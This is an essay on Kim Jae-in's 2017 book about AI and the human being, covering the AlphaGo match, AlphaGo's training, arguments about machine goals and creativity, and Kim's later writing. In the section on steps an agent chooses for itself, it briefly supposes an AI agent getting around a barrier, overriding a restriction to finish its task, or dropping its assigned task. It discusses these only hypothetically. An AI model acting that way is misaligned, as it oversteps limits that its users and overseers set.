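# Kim Jae-in's 2017 book 인공지능의 시대, 인간을 다시 묻다: its arguments and its reception

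## The AlphaGo match, the author and the book

*인공지능의 시대, 인간을 다시 묻다* ("The Age of Artificial Intelligence: Asking Again About the Human") is a 2017 book by the South Korean philosopher Kim Jae-in, who also spells his name Jaeyin or Jae-Yin Kim. Kim came to artificial intelligence from research on Friedrich Nietzsche and Gilles Deleuze. His book appeared the year after AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, in a five-game match in Seoul.

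Go, which Koreans call baduk, is a game for two players, who take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The rules are short, but there are too many possible continuations for any computer to check them all, and even a strong player may struggle to tell who is ahead in a half-finished game. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that getting a computer to play a reasonable game of Go would require either spelling out the principles of good strategy, which he thought more mysterious than those of chess, or designing a program that could learn, as AlphaGo later did. Until 2015 the best programs played like good amateurs.

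### The match in Seoul

DeepMind's program had already beaten one professional, the European champion Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reported the result in *Nature* on 28 January 2016. No program had beaten a professional at the full-sized game before, and the usual guess had been that it would take at least ten more years. But Fan was ranked 2 dan, while Lee held the top rank of 9 dan and had won 18 international titles. Lee predicted that he would win by a landslide.

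The games ran from 9 to 15 March 2016 at the Four Seasons Hotel, with live video and commentary. AlphaGo won the first three, which settled the match, then lost the fourth and won the fifth. Every game ended in resignation. After the second game, Hyung Gu Lynn wrote in a University of British Columbia memo that the shock in Go circles was palpable, because the leading professionals had been so sure a human would win. Lee said he was "nearly speechless" and had not felt ahead at any point in the second game. AlphaGo's 37th move in that game was one that most professionals would not have considered.

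The way AlphaGo won unsettled players as much as the score did. They had expected a computer to be dangerous late in the game, when the board fills up and calculation matters most. But AlphaGo was strong in the opening, which players considered the creative part, according to the publisher's account of Jang Kang-myoung's 2025 work of reportage, *The future came first*. Jang interviewed 30 current and former professionals for the book. Lee retired three years after the match. He explained that he had learned Go as a child as something like an art, and that "the art I had learned had collapsed".

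### The alarm in Korea

The reaction went well beyond Go. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* reported a Korean headline about the "horrifying evolution" of artificial intelligence. It also repeated a comment to *New Scientist* by Jeong Ahram, lead Go correspondent of the newspaper *JoongAng Ilbo*, that the mood was gloomy and many people drank on the evening after a defeat.

Newspapers also worried that South Korea was falling behind in an important growth industry, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*. On 17 March, two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced a plan to put about $860 million into artificial intelligence by 2020. She called Korean society "ironically lucky" to have had its "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save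 Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* described the plan as largely a response to Lee's defeat, but officials had probably begun earlier, since two days is very little time to design a programme of that size.

The match also gave new force to the slogan "fourth industrial revolution", which Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, had been using in his writing some months earlier. According to Korea Exposé, Park's government then drew up a plan for 2017 to train 6,500 experts in the industries that would lead this revolution, and put 20.2 billion won (around $18 million) into joint public and private AI projects. In a conference abstract, *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, Mi-seon Maeng (2018) of Seoul National University proposed to examine "AlphaGo shock" and "the Fourth Industrial Revolution" as buzzwords, along with the rhetoric of the people who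 used them.

Maeng also described Go as long regarded as a sanctum of human supremacy. This points to a different worry, which no research budget could settle, about what only humans could still do if a machine could win at Go. Korean scholars took up the question quickly. *AlphaGo Case Study* (2017), a journal article submitted seven months after the match, treated the games as an extended version of the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can be distinguished from a human's. AlphaGo played the machine, Lee played the human who bears witness to what a human is, and the spectators played the interrogator. The article adopted the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that intelligence is social, so that the test fundamentally separates members of a society from outsiders. On this view, the spectators' acceptance mattered more than the program's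 performance.

The comparison is loose, because everybody in Seoul knew which player was the machine, while Turing's interrogator does not. But it fits how people talked about the games, since much of the commentary was about whether a move looked like one a human would play.

### How AlphaGo worked

Machine learning means building a program by adjusting it to data or feedback instead of writing every rule by hand. The parts of AlphaGo that learned were neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Training sets the strength of the connections. Silver and colleagues gave the networks the board as a 19-by-19 image and used the same broad type of network that had recently done well at classifying photographs and recognising faces. Such a network starts from small overlapping patches of the image and builds a more abstract description of the whole, layer by layer.

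AlphaGo used its networks to shrink a search. A program that looks ahead must search a tree of possibilities, in which every legal move branches into all the legal replies. In Go there are roughly 250 legal moves at a typical turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns. The "policy network" narrowed the tree by picking out the moves worth looking at. The program also did not have to follow every line to the end of the game, because a "value network" estimated from a position who would win.

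DeepMind trained AlphaGo in stages, beginning with supervised learning, which uses examples that come with the right answer. The examples were about 30 million positions from 160,000 games that strong players had played on an internet server. For each position, the policy network had to predict the next move, and the right answer was the move the human had played. When the prediction was wrong, the training procedure adjusted the network's connection strengths slightly to make the human's move more probable. By the end of this stage, the network had learned to imitate strong players, including their mistakes, and it predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time in positions that were not in its training data.

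The next stage was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward signal that measures how well the program did. A copy of the policy network played many games against earlier versions of itself, which DeepMind picked at random so that the network would not become good at beating only one style of play. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a win, training made every move the network had played in that game slightly more probable, and after a loss slightly less. This is crude, since a winner also plays bad moves, but over a very large number of games the bad moves turn up more often in defeats, so their probability falls. The improved network won more than 80 percent of its games against the original network.

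Self-play also supplied the training data for the value network. Silver and colleagues generated another 30 million positions, labelled each with the eventual winner, and trained the network to predict that result. They took each position from a different game. When they had used many positions from the same game, the network tended to memorise outcomes, because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share the same winner. This stage was again supervised learning, but the labels now came from the program's own games.

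During a match AlphaGo combined all this in a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the tree by running many simulated continuations. For each move in the tree the program kept three numbers: P, the probability that the policy network gave the move; N, the number of simulations that had tried it so far; and Q, the average result of those simulations. Each simulation went down the tree by choosing, at every turn, the move with the highest value of

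Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where c is a constant (the published formula has a further factor, which matters little here). At the start N is zero everywhere, so the policy network's suggestions dominate. As a move collects visits the second term shrinks, and its actual results decide whether the search returns to it. When a simulation reached a position not yet in the tree, AlphaGo judged it in two ways. It asked the value network for an estimate, and it played the game out to the end at high speed with a much simpler policy. It then took the average of the two and passed the result back up to every move along the path. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move that its simulations had visited most.

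The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui still relied on human play. To propose moves during its search, it used a network trained on human games, which worked better for this purpose than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because humans consider several promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games.

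AlphaGo received the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by a large margin, so it maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a line with a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points. This explains some of what puzzled the commentators in Seoul, since some moves that looked like mistakes gave up points that the program did not need.

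Researchers call a system like this an agent, which means it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. AlphaGo's surroundings were a Go board, and DeepMind set its goal through the reward. Its designers did not decide what it would play within those limits. One of them said the team had programmed the machine but had no idea what moves it would come up with. Textbooks usually also list unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in data that come without right answers, but AlphaGo did not use it.

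### Kim Jae-in and his book

Kim was in his late forties when the book came out. The newspaper interview *AI '딸깍' 너머의 힘…스스로 생각하는 사람만 살아남는다* (Edaily, 2026) gives his age as 57 and his post as professor at the Institute of Comparative Culture (비교문화연구소) of Kyung Hee University in Seoul. He has worked on Nietzsche, who died in 1900, and Deleuze, a French philosopher who died in 1995 and wrote several of his best-known books with the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Neither Nietzsche nor Deleuze wrote about machine learning. Kim has also translated Deleuze into Korean.

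The publisher's text for Kim's *Humans, don't be discouraged yet* (October 2024) describes him as a philosopher of science who extended his research to that field from modern philosophy, and says he has worked on artificial intelligence for more than a decade. That would mean he started in 2014 or earlier, before the match in Seoul, so AlphaGo would have given him an audience for an interest he already had. However, the date is approximate and comes from promotional text.

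By 2017 Korean readers already had other books prompted by the match. In 2016 Jeong Ahram, the Go correspondent, published *이세돌의 일주일* ("Lee Sedol's Week"), a close-up account of the match, and Kam Dong-keun published *바둑으로 읽는 인공지능* ("Reading Artificial Intelligence through Go"). Kim's title is broader. It mentions neither Go nor AlphaGo, and the word 다시 ("again") implies that the new technology has reopened an old question about the human being.

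Only the book's author, title and year are established. The publisher, length, table of contents and Kim's statement of purpose have not been confirmed. Nor has it been confirmed which methods the book's survey of machine learning covers, in how much depth, or what lesson it draws from AlphaGo. The technical account above is DeepMind's and does not summarize Kim's.

His later writing cannot fill the gap. The 2024 book explains large language models, neural networks that are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five years after *인공지능의 시대, 인간을 다시 묻다*. When Kim wrote the 2017 book for readers who had watched Lee lose, he had in mind AlphaGo, which played one board game extremely well but could not hold a conversation.

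## What the book says AI can and cannot do

Kim's wording on this subject in 2017 is not established. The closest firm statement comes from seven years later, when Kim compared ChatGPT to a multi-tool knife and wrote that it does not act as a subject with its own goals. Anyone could have made the same claim in 2017, and a serious argument for it needs little more than the textbook definition of an agent and Turing's 1950 paper. Nothing confirms that Kim made this argument, so it has to be judged on its own merits.

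### Why an AI's goals might always come from outside

The standard textbook is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They define an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, such as motors or a screen. This definition is broad enough to include even a thermostat. They judge how well an agent does with a performance measure, which scores the effects of its actions on its surroundings. A rational agent picks the action with the best expected score, given what it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge its designers built in.

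The measure has to be separate from what the agent perceives. A chess program may register that the opposing king is in checkmate, but nothing in the position makes checkmate good. Russell and Norvig recommend thinking of the measure as lying outside a learning agent, since an agent that could edit it could improve its score by making the measure less demanding. They also call an agent autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own experience rather than its designers' prior knowledge, so an agent could be highly autonomous in this narrow sense without having had any say in its purpose.

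From here the argument takes five steps:

1. An artificial agent needs a standard that ranks some outcomes above others. Otherwise it has no basis for choosing one action over another.
2. The agent cannot find this standard in what it perceives. It cannot learn it from scratch either, because learning means getting better by some standard that is already in place.
3. So the standard comes from outside the agent, in practice from the people who build or use it.
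4. An agent has a problem only when its situation falls short of what the standard ranks highest. Whoever sets the standard therefore sets the problem too.
5. So an AI can solve problems, but it does no problem-setting, which means deciding which question to pursue or which goal to adopt.

This conclusion could be true even if a machine beat every human at every task people gave it, so it is harder to refute than many older objections to artificial intelligence. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared artificial intelligence to alchemy. He argued that a computer working in separate, definite steps could not have the kind of skill that humans acquire through their bodies and apply in context. A successful new program could refute a claim like that. It would not refute the argument about goals, or at least not in the same way, because somebody would still have given the program its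 goal.

AlphaGo fits all five steps. DeepMind supplied the rules, the aim of winning and the reward, and everything that surprised the commentators followed from those. The program could look for a better way to win, but it could not decide to aim for an elegant game or to risk losing by trying an interesting opening. DeepMind even chose the threshold at which it resigned.

In the fourth game, for example, AlphaGo followed Lee's 78th move with several moves so poor that one professional commentator compared them to a beginner's. Lee said they were closer to a bug than a mistake. This is probably partly because a program rewarded only for winning has little basis for choosing a sensible losing move over a silly one, whereas a human player who is losing can still try to lose by less or play respectably.

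### Turing's answer to Lovelace

Both sides can draw on Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He began with a parlour game in which a man and a woman, hidden from an interrogator, answer questions in writing. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He predicted that in about fifty years machines would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

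The rules of the Turing test set the machine's goal, which is to pass for a human, and the rules of Go also set the player's goal. Both games measure how well a player pursues a given goal, so neither could show whether the player can choose its own.

Turing also discussed an objection close to the argument about goals. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer would originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from what they had been taught.

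Turing's proposal for a learning machine took up the idea of a seed. Kim Ji-yeon (2017) explains in *AlphaGo Case Study* that Turing thought a program with everything worked out beforehand would have nothing left to learn. He thought it better to build a simple "child machine" and educate it with rewards and punishments, along with a random element to speed up the search for good behaviour. Such a machine could observe the results of its actions and rewrite its own program.

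Lovelace's point about orders no longer applies here, since nobody would have told the machine what to do in each case. The point about goals still holds, because in Turing's description the machine rewrites its program to achieve some purpose more effectively, and the teacher gives the rewards.

### A limit in principle, or a description of 2017?

His remark about the seed is the bigger problem, because it applies to people as well. Nobody chooses to feel hungry or to want a parent's approval, and most of what adults pursue comes in some way from upbringing and evolution. If a goal that comes from outside is not one's own, it is hard to see how any human goal could be.

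A defender of the argument therefore needs to distinguish being given a goal from being unable to change it. The most promising distinction is that people can revise their goals. A person can reject an ambition that a parent instilled, or go on hunger strike, while AlphaGo had no way to decide that winning did not matter.

But this is a fact about how DeepMind built AlphaGo. Keeping the standard out of the agent's reach is good engineering advice, but engineers can ignore it. They could write a program that sets new goals from time to time and drops old ones. The defender can reply that the designers also wrote the procedure for setting goals, so the goals still come from outside. That is true, but by that reasoning no machine could pass, and people would fail too, since they did not design the minds with which they revise their goals.

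The argument is sound for AlphaGo and for any other system that pursues a fixed reward it cannot alter, but it does not extend to every possible machine. In *Computers Are Not Curious*, an interview with Nickl, the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems flexibly. He holds that computers do not pursue goals of their own, or at least not yet, which leaves open the possibility that future machines will.

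### Two Korean accounts from 2017

In *지능의 탄생* (*The Birth of Intelligence*), published the same year as Kim's book, the neuroscientist Lee Dae-yeol, who studies decision-making at Johns Hopkins University, distinguished living things from machines in a different way. According to the publisher's account of the revised edition, Lee treats intelligence as the ability to consider the possible actions in a situation and choose the most appropriate one. Fast calculation is not enough, since nobody calls a pocket calculator highly intelligent. Living things had to become versatile because their problems keep changing and often have no objectively right answer.

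Lee Dae-yeol explains the brain with principal-agent theory, which economists use for cases where one party delegates work to another. Genes cannot do everything themselves, so they use a brain, much as a business owner hires and pays a worker. The brain's activity serves the genes, though the brain benefits too. On this account, even the human brain began with a job that something else gave it, which complicates any attempt to distinguish humans from machines by where their goals come from.

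Lee Dae-yeol thinks the difference lies in self-replication. His example is Curiosity, the rover that landed on Mars in 2012. It is more versatile than AlphaGo because it drives itself, divides its energy between tasks and edits the images it sends home. But he denies that it has real intelligence, and argues that people who think it does are mistaking some features of intelligence for the whole. In his view, machines will remain proxies for humans unless they begin to copy themselves, however many abilities they surpass us in.

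This limit would no longer apply if machines started to reproduce. It is not obvious that copying alone should matter so much, since computer viruses already copy themselves and hardly anyone thinks they are intelligent. The claim is more plausible if it is about what a long history of replication and selection produces: creatures for which some outcomes are good or bad, whatever anyone else wants. But that describes how living things came to have interests, and leaves open whether a machine could get them in another way.

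Kim Ji-yeon, a researcher in science and technology studies at Korea University, was more interested in the spectators, who were the judges in this reading of the match. Their attitude to the machine changed within days. Commentators began calling the program "Master Al" (알사범). They also grew careful about criticising its moves, and said that a move looked good "to human eyes" when they would once have just called it good. The Korea Baduk Association gave AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan certificate, which nobody seems to have thought improper.

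Kim Ji-yeon interprets this as social recognition. The spectators accepted AlphaGo as an opponent of comparable standing, though they did not mistake it for a human and it had not understood Go as humans do. The evidence is mostly remarks from broadcasts and interviews, which are a better guide to how professionals talked under pressure than to what the wider public believed, and a nickname may be partly a joke. Another Korean article from 2017, *인공지능과 철학적 인간학* ("Artificial Intelligence and Philosophical Anthropology"), was more critical of treating machines as opponents. It traced the familiar picture of hostility between humans and machines to the Turing test, which makes them competitors, and called the resulting fear of domination irrational.

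The technical part of *AlphaGo Case Study* explains that the reward function defines the goal in reinforcement learning, which is what the argument that an AI's goals come from outside it requires. Later in the paper, Kim Ji-yeon writes that AlphaGo could discover goals by itself. The two statements are compatible if the second refers to intermediate goals, such as board positions worth reaching on the way to a win, which AlphaGo learned to judge from self-play.

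Kim Ji-yeon also saw signs of independence in the games that AlphaGo played against itself. In one game, the copy playing Black predicted that White would reply at a particular point, but White played a better move elsewhere and won. The article infers that the two copies were becoming distinct individuals because they had evaluated the same position differently. Chance is a simpler explanation, since AlphaGo's search involves random sampling and two runs from the same position can produce different results. The copies also had the same aim of winning and differed only in how to achieve it.

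### Steps that an agent chooses for itself

In Go the aim is exact. An agent with a looser task has more to decide for itself and may do things that nobody asked for. Such actions don't contradict the argument if the agent chooses them as steps toward an assigned goal, even if the machine seems to be following its own agenda. AlphaGo chose such steps all the time. Nobody at DeepMind intended its 37th move in the second game, but the move served the aim that DeepMind had set. An agent that got around a barrier to finish its task would be doing something similar, though the consequences could be far worse.

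Conflicting instructions cause more trouble for the third step, in which the standard comes from the people who build or use the system. Suppose people give an agent a task and a restriction, and it cannot satisfy both. If it puts the task first, it acts on a ranking that nobody chose. The ranking presumably came from training, so its cause lies outside the agent, but no person set it as a goal. AlphaGo did not raise this problem, because DeepMind had defined its reward as a single number.

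The line between a goal and a step towards it also blurs when the goal is vague. An agent told to win at Go is given a nearly complete definition of success, but one told to find a better training method has to decide which question to ask first. A human scientist with a grant to study cancer is in much the same position, and we usually say that she sets her own problems. If so, the agent also sets some of its own problems, perhaps badly, and the argument holds only for the broadest goal.

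A clear counterexample would have to reach that top level. The system would have to drop its assigned task and keep pursuing an aim nobody had asked for, across many different settings.

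## What the book says about human beings

People have often defined human beings by something that no animal or machine can do. Such a definition depends on the machines of its time, so a new machine can force people to revise it. That alone would be a good reason for a book about artificial intelligence to ask about human beings.

René Descartes, the French philosopher who held that mind and body are separate substances, imagined a machine that looked and moved like a person in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He proposed two ways to tell it apart from a real person. First, it could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it. Second, it might do some things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others because it would need a special arrangement of parts for each task. He thought reason, by contrast, works in every kind of situation.

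AlphaGo matched this description almost perfectly. It played Go better than Lee Sedol and could do nothing else, so a follower of Descartes could have accepted its win without changing their mind. Chatbots built on large language models are much harder for Descartes to explain, since they can talk about nearly anything and handle many kinds of task. They take away most of the evidence he offered for an immaterial mind, though they do not disprove that one exists.

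Some Korean philosophers looked for a more secure way to define human beings than listing their abilities. *A Philosophical Reflection on Human Beings in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) turned to the 18th-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, for whom mind, morality and empathy make people persons with dignity. A person who loses at Go has as much dignity as before, so no defeat by a machine can refute this claim. But the article also calls consciousness a mysterious black box, and if nobody knows how consciousness arises, it is hard to be sure that only humans can have it.

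In *인간과 인공지능의 미래* ("The Future of Human Being and Artificial Intelligence"), Park Chan-kook (2018) took up a complaint about the debate over strong and weak AI, in which people argue about whether a machine could really have a mind or only act as if it did. Critics say the people in this debate measure machines against humans without noticing it. The critics would rather accept that the two differ in essence and stop ranking them on one scale. On that view, we learn little about people from AlphaGo's victory, much as we learn little about runners from cars. The critics still have to explain what the essential difference is.

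### Plato, Nietzsche and Deleuze

It is unclear which of these routes Kim took in 2017, or which abilities he treated as distinctively human. There is better evidence for his later view. In slides for a talk in Seoul in November 2023, he wrote that generative AI challenged people in creative work, and that they had to build humanness and human uniqueness anew. This wording suggests that, at least by 2023, he thought of human uniqueness as something people must work to create rather than a fixed fact about the species.

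The same slides use Plato's image of the soul as a chariot whose driver has to control two horses, one obedient and one unruly. Kim wrote that technology today has an accelerator but no brake or steering wheel, and that philosophy should supply them. Plato's driver and horses belong to one soul, but Kim separates them, so that technology provides the power and people provide the direction. This assumes that the machine has no driver of its own, which the argument that its goals come from outside was supposed to prove.

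In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche, whom Kim had studied closely, called the human being the animal whose nature is not yet settled. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, he described humans as the creatures that assign value to things, and he thought that valuing was a way of creating. If he was right, people have no finished essence that a machine could copy, and they are unique because they keep deciding what matters.

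Deleuze's work makes it harder to rely on a contrast between human beings and machines. Kim translated *Anti-Oedipus* and *A Thousand Plateaus*, which Deleuze wrote with Guattari, according to the publisher's text for Kim's *Battle of Ideas* (2019). *Anti-Oedipus* opens by describing living bodies as machines connected to other machines, as a baby's mouth is to a breast. Kim therefore knew at least one account in which something can be both human and a machine, though translating it does not imply agreement.

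In *Bergsonism* (1966), Deleuze also attacked the idea that thinking consists mainly of finding solutions. He traced it to the classroom, where the teacher sets the problems and the pupils solve them, and argued that real freedom includes the power to set the problems. His argument is close to the distinction between problem-setting and problem-solving, and it would have been an obvious one for Kim to draw on after AlphaGo, though he may or may not have used it in the 2017 book.

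### Move 37

When people say what machines lack, they most often mention creativity. The best test case from the time of Kim's book is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee, on 10 March 2016.

AlphaGo, playing black, placed a stone diagonally next to a white one, on the side facing the centre of the board. Go players call this a shoulder hit and use it to press an opponent down towards the edge. They normally play it on the fourth line from the edge, against a stone on the third, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth. Players usually think this gives the opponent too much safe territory along the side, in exchange for influence in the centre that may prove useless.

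In an essay on AlphaGo and the limits of translation, the art critic An Jin-guk describes how the television commentator Song Tae-gon, a 9-dan professional, reacted to one of AlphaGo's moves. An does not number the move, but it is almost certainly the 37th. Song wondered whether Aja Huang, who was placing the stones for AlphaGo, had made a slip. He said that an amateur would be severely scolded for such a move, and that in an online game he would have been certain the opponent had misclicked. A little later he took this back and said that it did not look like a mistake.

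According to An, the professionals first assumed that the computer was incompetent, then suspended judgement as it kept winning. They still could not explain the move. The move's reputation therefore depends partly on AlphaGo's win, and if AlphaGo had lost, many people might remember the move as a blunder.

The move was creative by a widely accepted definition. Zappulli notes in *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* that most philosophers and psychologists agree that creativity is the capacity to produce new and valuable ideas. The move was valuable because it helped win the game, and it was new in a fairly strong sense. David Silver of DeepMind told Cade Metz of *Wired* after the game that AlphaGo, which had learned from people, had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand. This low probability counted against the move in AlphaGo's search,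 so AlphaGo must have chosen it because of the results of its simulations.

Sceptics can accept all this and still deny that AlphaGo was creative. It chose the move because it gave the best chance of winning, and did not recognise that the move was surprising or beautiful. A human who tries a wild move usually knows that it is wild. An cites the Russian semiotician Yuri Lotman, who thought that an intelligent being must always have a real choice between acting rationally and doing something mad. The move looked mad to Song, but it was rational by AlphaGo's calculations.

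Zappulli objects on different grounds. He draws on the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text from the Warring States period, to argue that human creativity means seeing reality in new ways, while machines only recombine old ideas. He thinks that seeing in new ways takes a living body that interacts with the world and tries out different ways of grasping it. Move 37 is hard to reconcile with this view, because AlphaGo had no body yet valued the centre of the board in a way that trained humans did not. Zappulli could fairly reply that a Go board is a closed world with nothing further to perceive. But that reply limits his claim to activities less closed than Go, and he would still need to show that a body is necessary for producing the new idea as well as for experiencing it.

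### Jang's case against a human monopoly

The novelist Jang goes further than most people who called the move creative. In *먼저 온 미래* (*The future came first*), he writes that there is "no basis for saying" that only humans have creativity, literary talent or anything else a novel requires, and he calls this the lesson of AlphaGo.

Jang's reasoning is strongest as a point about evidence. Professional players were sure that the creative part of Go was safe from computers, and they were wrong. Novelists who feel sure that their work is different have the same kind of evidence, long experience and a strong feeling. Jang accepts that literature differs from Go, but he does not think this proves that a machine could never write a great novel.

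A column on the website of UNIST, a science and technology university in Ulsan, extends the same reasoning to music. AlphaGo learned patterns from game records, so a program could learn from scores how people compose songs. The column concedes that human experts are still ahead, because creative work has no fixed right answer. This is a problem for the comparison, since AlphaGo could improve by playing itself only because the rules of Go determine who wins. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether one novel is better than another. The lack of such a test makes training harder but not impossible, and human writers also learn without one.

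Jang also asked players what distinctively human Go would be. They mentioned mistakes, expressions and gestures that reveal feelings, and the stories around a game, none of which has anything to do with playing well. Jang expects something similar in literature. If a machine could produce hundreds of masterpieces a day, readers might pay more attention to a writer with an unusual life, even one who wrote badly. People would still have something of their own, but it would no longer be the excellence many of them had cared about.

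Jang claims that nobody has shown creativity to be exclusively human. This leaves the question open, and is weaker than claiming that machines are already creative in every sense. His publisher's text describes imagining a better future as something only humans can do and AI "cannot yet do", though "yet" implies that AI might someday do it too. In the same text, the publisher asks whether machines that play creative Go might someday solve difficult mathematical problems creatively. Machines had done so within about a year of the book's publication.

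### Finding an answer, posing a question, judging its worth

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a straight row, each one unit from the next, give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours at distance one and each pair is shared by two points. A finer grid gives even more pairs. If five grid steps make one unit, a point in the middle has 12 others at distance one. Four are straight along the grid lines, and eight are three steps along one axis and four along the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². The total is then close to 6*n* for a large grid.

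Even with the best spacing, the number of pairs in such grids grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any positive number ε, the maximum number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* was large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. For some fixed ε, there are ever larger sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs.

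The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near a point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. This is true in one dimension because the only polynomials with a constant, non-zero slope are straight lines such as 2*x* + 3, which (*x* − 3)/2 undoes. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had refuted the conjecture in three or more dimensions.

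To check such a counterexample, a mathematician can compute the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Something had to guide the search towards it, much as AlphaGo's networks guided its search through possible moves.

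Both results involve finding new answers that mathematicians had sought for decades, so anyone who based human uniqueness on the ability to find what no human had found would now have to give up that claim. The results are also harder to dismiss as feats inside a closed game, although mathematics resembles Go in having a strict standard of success.

The two results provide much less evidence about posing questions, because human mathematicians had posed both problems long before the models existed. Deleuze quotes the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who thought that invention in mathematics consists mostly of raising the problem and creating the terms in which to state it. The unit distance problem doesn't fit this view well, since a schoolchild can understand the question but the answer took 80 years. A model also has to decide which smaller questions to try on the way to a proof. So there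 is some evidence that machines can pose questions to help solve a problem they already have, but these two results are no evidence that they can choose the problem.

Computers can check whether a proof is correct, but judging whether a result is worth having is a different task. Erdős put a rough price on some answers by offering cash prizes for his problems. A model could learn to predict which problems mathematicians will value, just as AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict human moves. This would be useful, but it would begin as imitation. Young mathematicians also begin by imitating their teachers, and some later develop their own taste. Evaluation and the creation of new standards were central to Kim's 2024 argument, and the results of 2026 do little to weaken that part of it.

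In Go, machines have already largely taken over the judging of moves. Jang found that fans no longer want commentators' own opinions and instead want them to explain the AI's recommendations simply. Fans could accept this because moves can be judged by whether they win games. Mathematicians have no comparable measure for deciding which question deserves 20 years of work.

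## Reception in Korea and Kim's later books

Very little is known about how Korean readers and critics received the 2017 book. There is no confirmed newspaper review or author interview from 2017 or 2018, and no confirmed prize, reprint or scholarly citation. The 2018 Korean articles on Kant and on the future of human beings dealt with related questions, but it is unclear whether either was a response to Kim. This lack of evidence does not mean that the book had few readers or little influence.

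Kim's later career is easier to follow, though much of the praise comes from people selling his books. The publisher of *Humans, don't be discouraged yet* (2024), for example, calls him a leading scholar of artificial intelligence. In 2026 a provincial library announced a lecture by him, and a national newspaper interviewed him for its books pages. These are better evidence that he has an audience, but they don't show that he gained it through the 2017 book.

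### A book about chatbots for teenagers

The 2024 book has 144 pages and eleven short chapters, written simply enough for teenagers. Kim begins with the gaps in generative AI (programs that produce text or images on request), then considers what those gaps reveal about people, and finally what young people should study. According to the publisher, the more Kim compares people with AI, the prouder he is to be human.

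The publisher's text is sometimes more sweeping than Kim's writing. In it, the publisher claims that AI will never match what is unique about humans and cannot become a subject in its own right, however many functions it has. Kim's passage on goals is about what ChatGPT does at present. But he is as categorical as the publisher when he writes about art and judgement.

### Learning from text alone

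Kim argues that a language model does not distinguish fact from fantasy, or an encyclopedia from a rumour, because it learns from all of them as equal data. People made up Zeus, Hercules, Pinocchio and Anne of Green Gables and put them into words, and those words are now part of the text that models train on.

This is a fair description of the basic training procedure. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next word. Its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 if *p* is 0.01. Training adjusts the connection strengths to lower the average penalty. The formula doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true, so a line about Pinocchio's nose counts the same as a line about the French Revolution.

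But the trained model may still be able to tell the two apart. Encyclopedias describe Pinocchio as a character invented by Carlo Collodi, and histories never mention him among the people of 19th-century Italy. A model that keeps track of this difference will predict both kinds of text better, so training reinforces this. Developers also filter their data, give more weight to some sources than to others, and train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. A chatbot asked whether Pinocchio was a real person will say no. Kim's point is stronger where a false belief is widespread and few texts correct it, because a model that has only read about the matter may repeat the error.

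His other point about text is harder to answer. The publisher summarises it with the example of love: people have not written down everything they have experienced of it, and a model trained on their writing cannot know what is missing. By the time the book came out, the leading chatbots could also take in images and sound, so "only text" was already too narrow. The publisher's text even lists the image generator Midjourney among the products based on language models, although a program like that has to learn from pictures too. Kim could reply that a photograph of a lemon is still only a record of one and does not convey its taste. The argument would then be about whether understanding requires a body, and the book has a separate chapter on whether robots could provide one.

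### A thousand pictures and no judge

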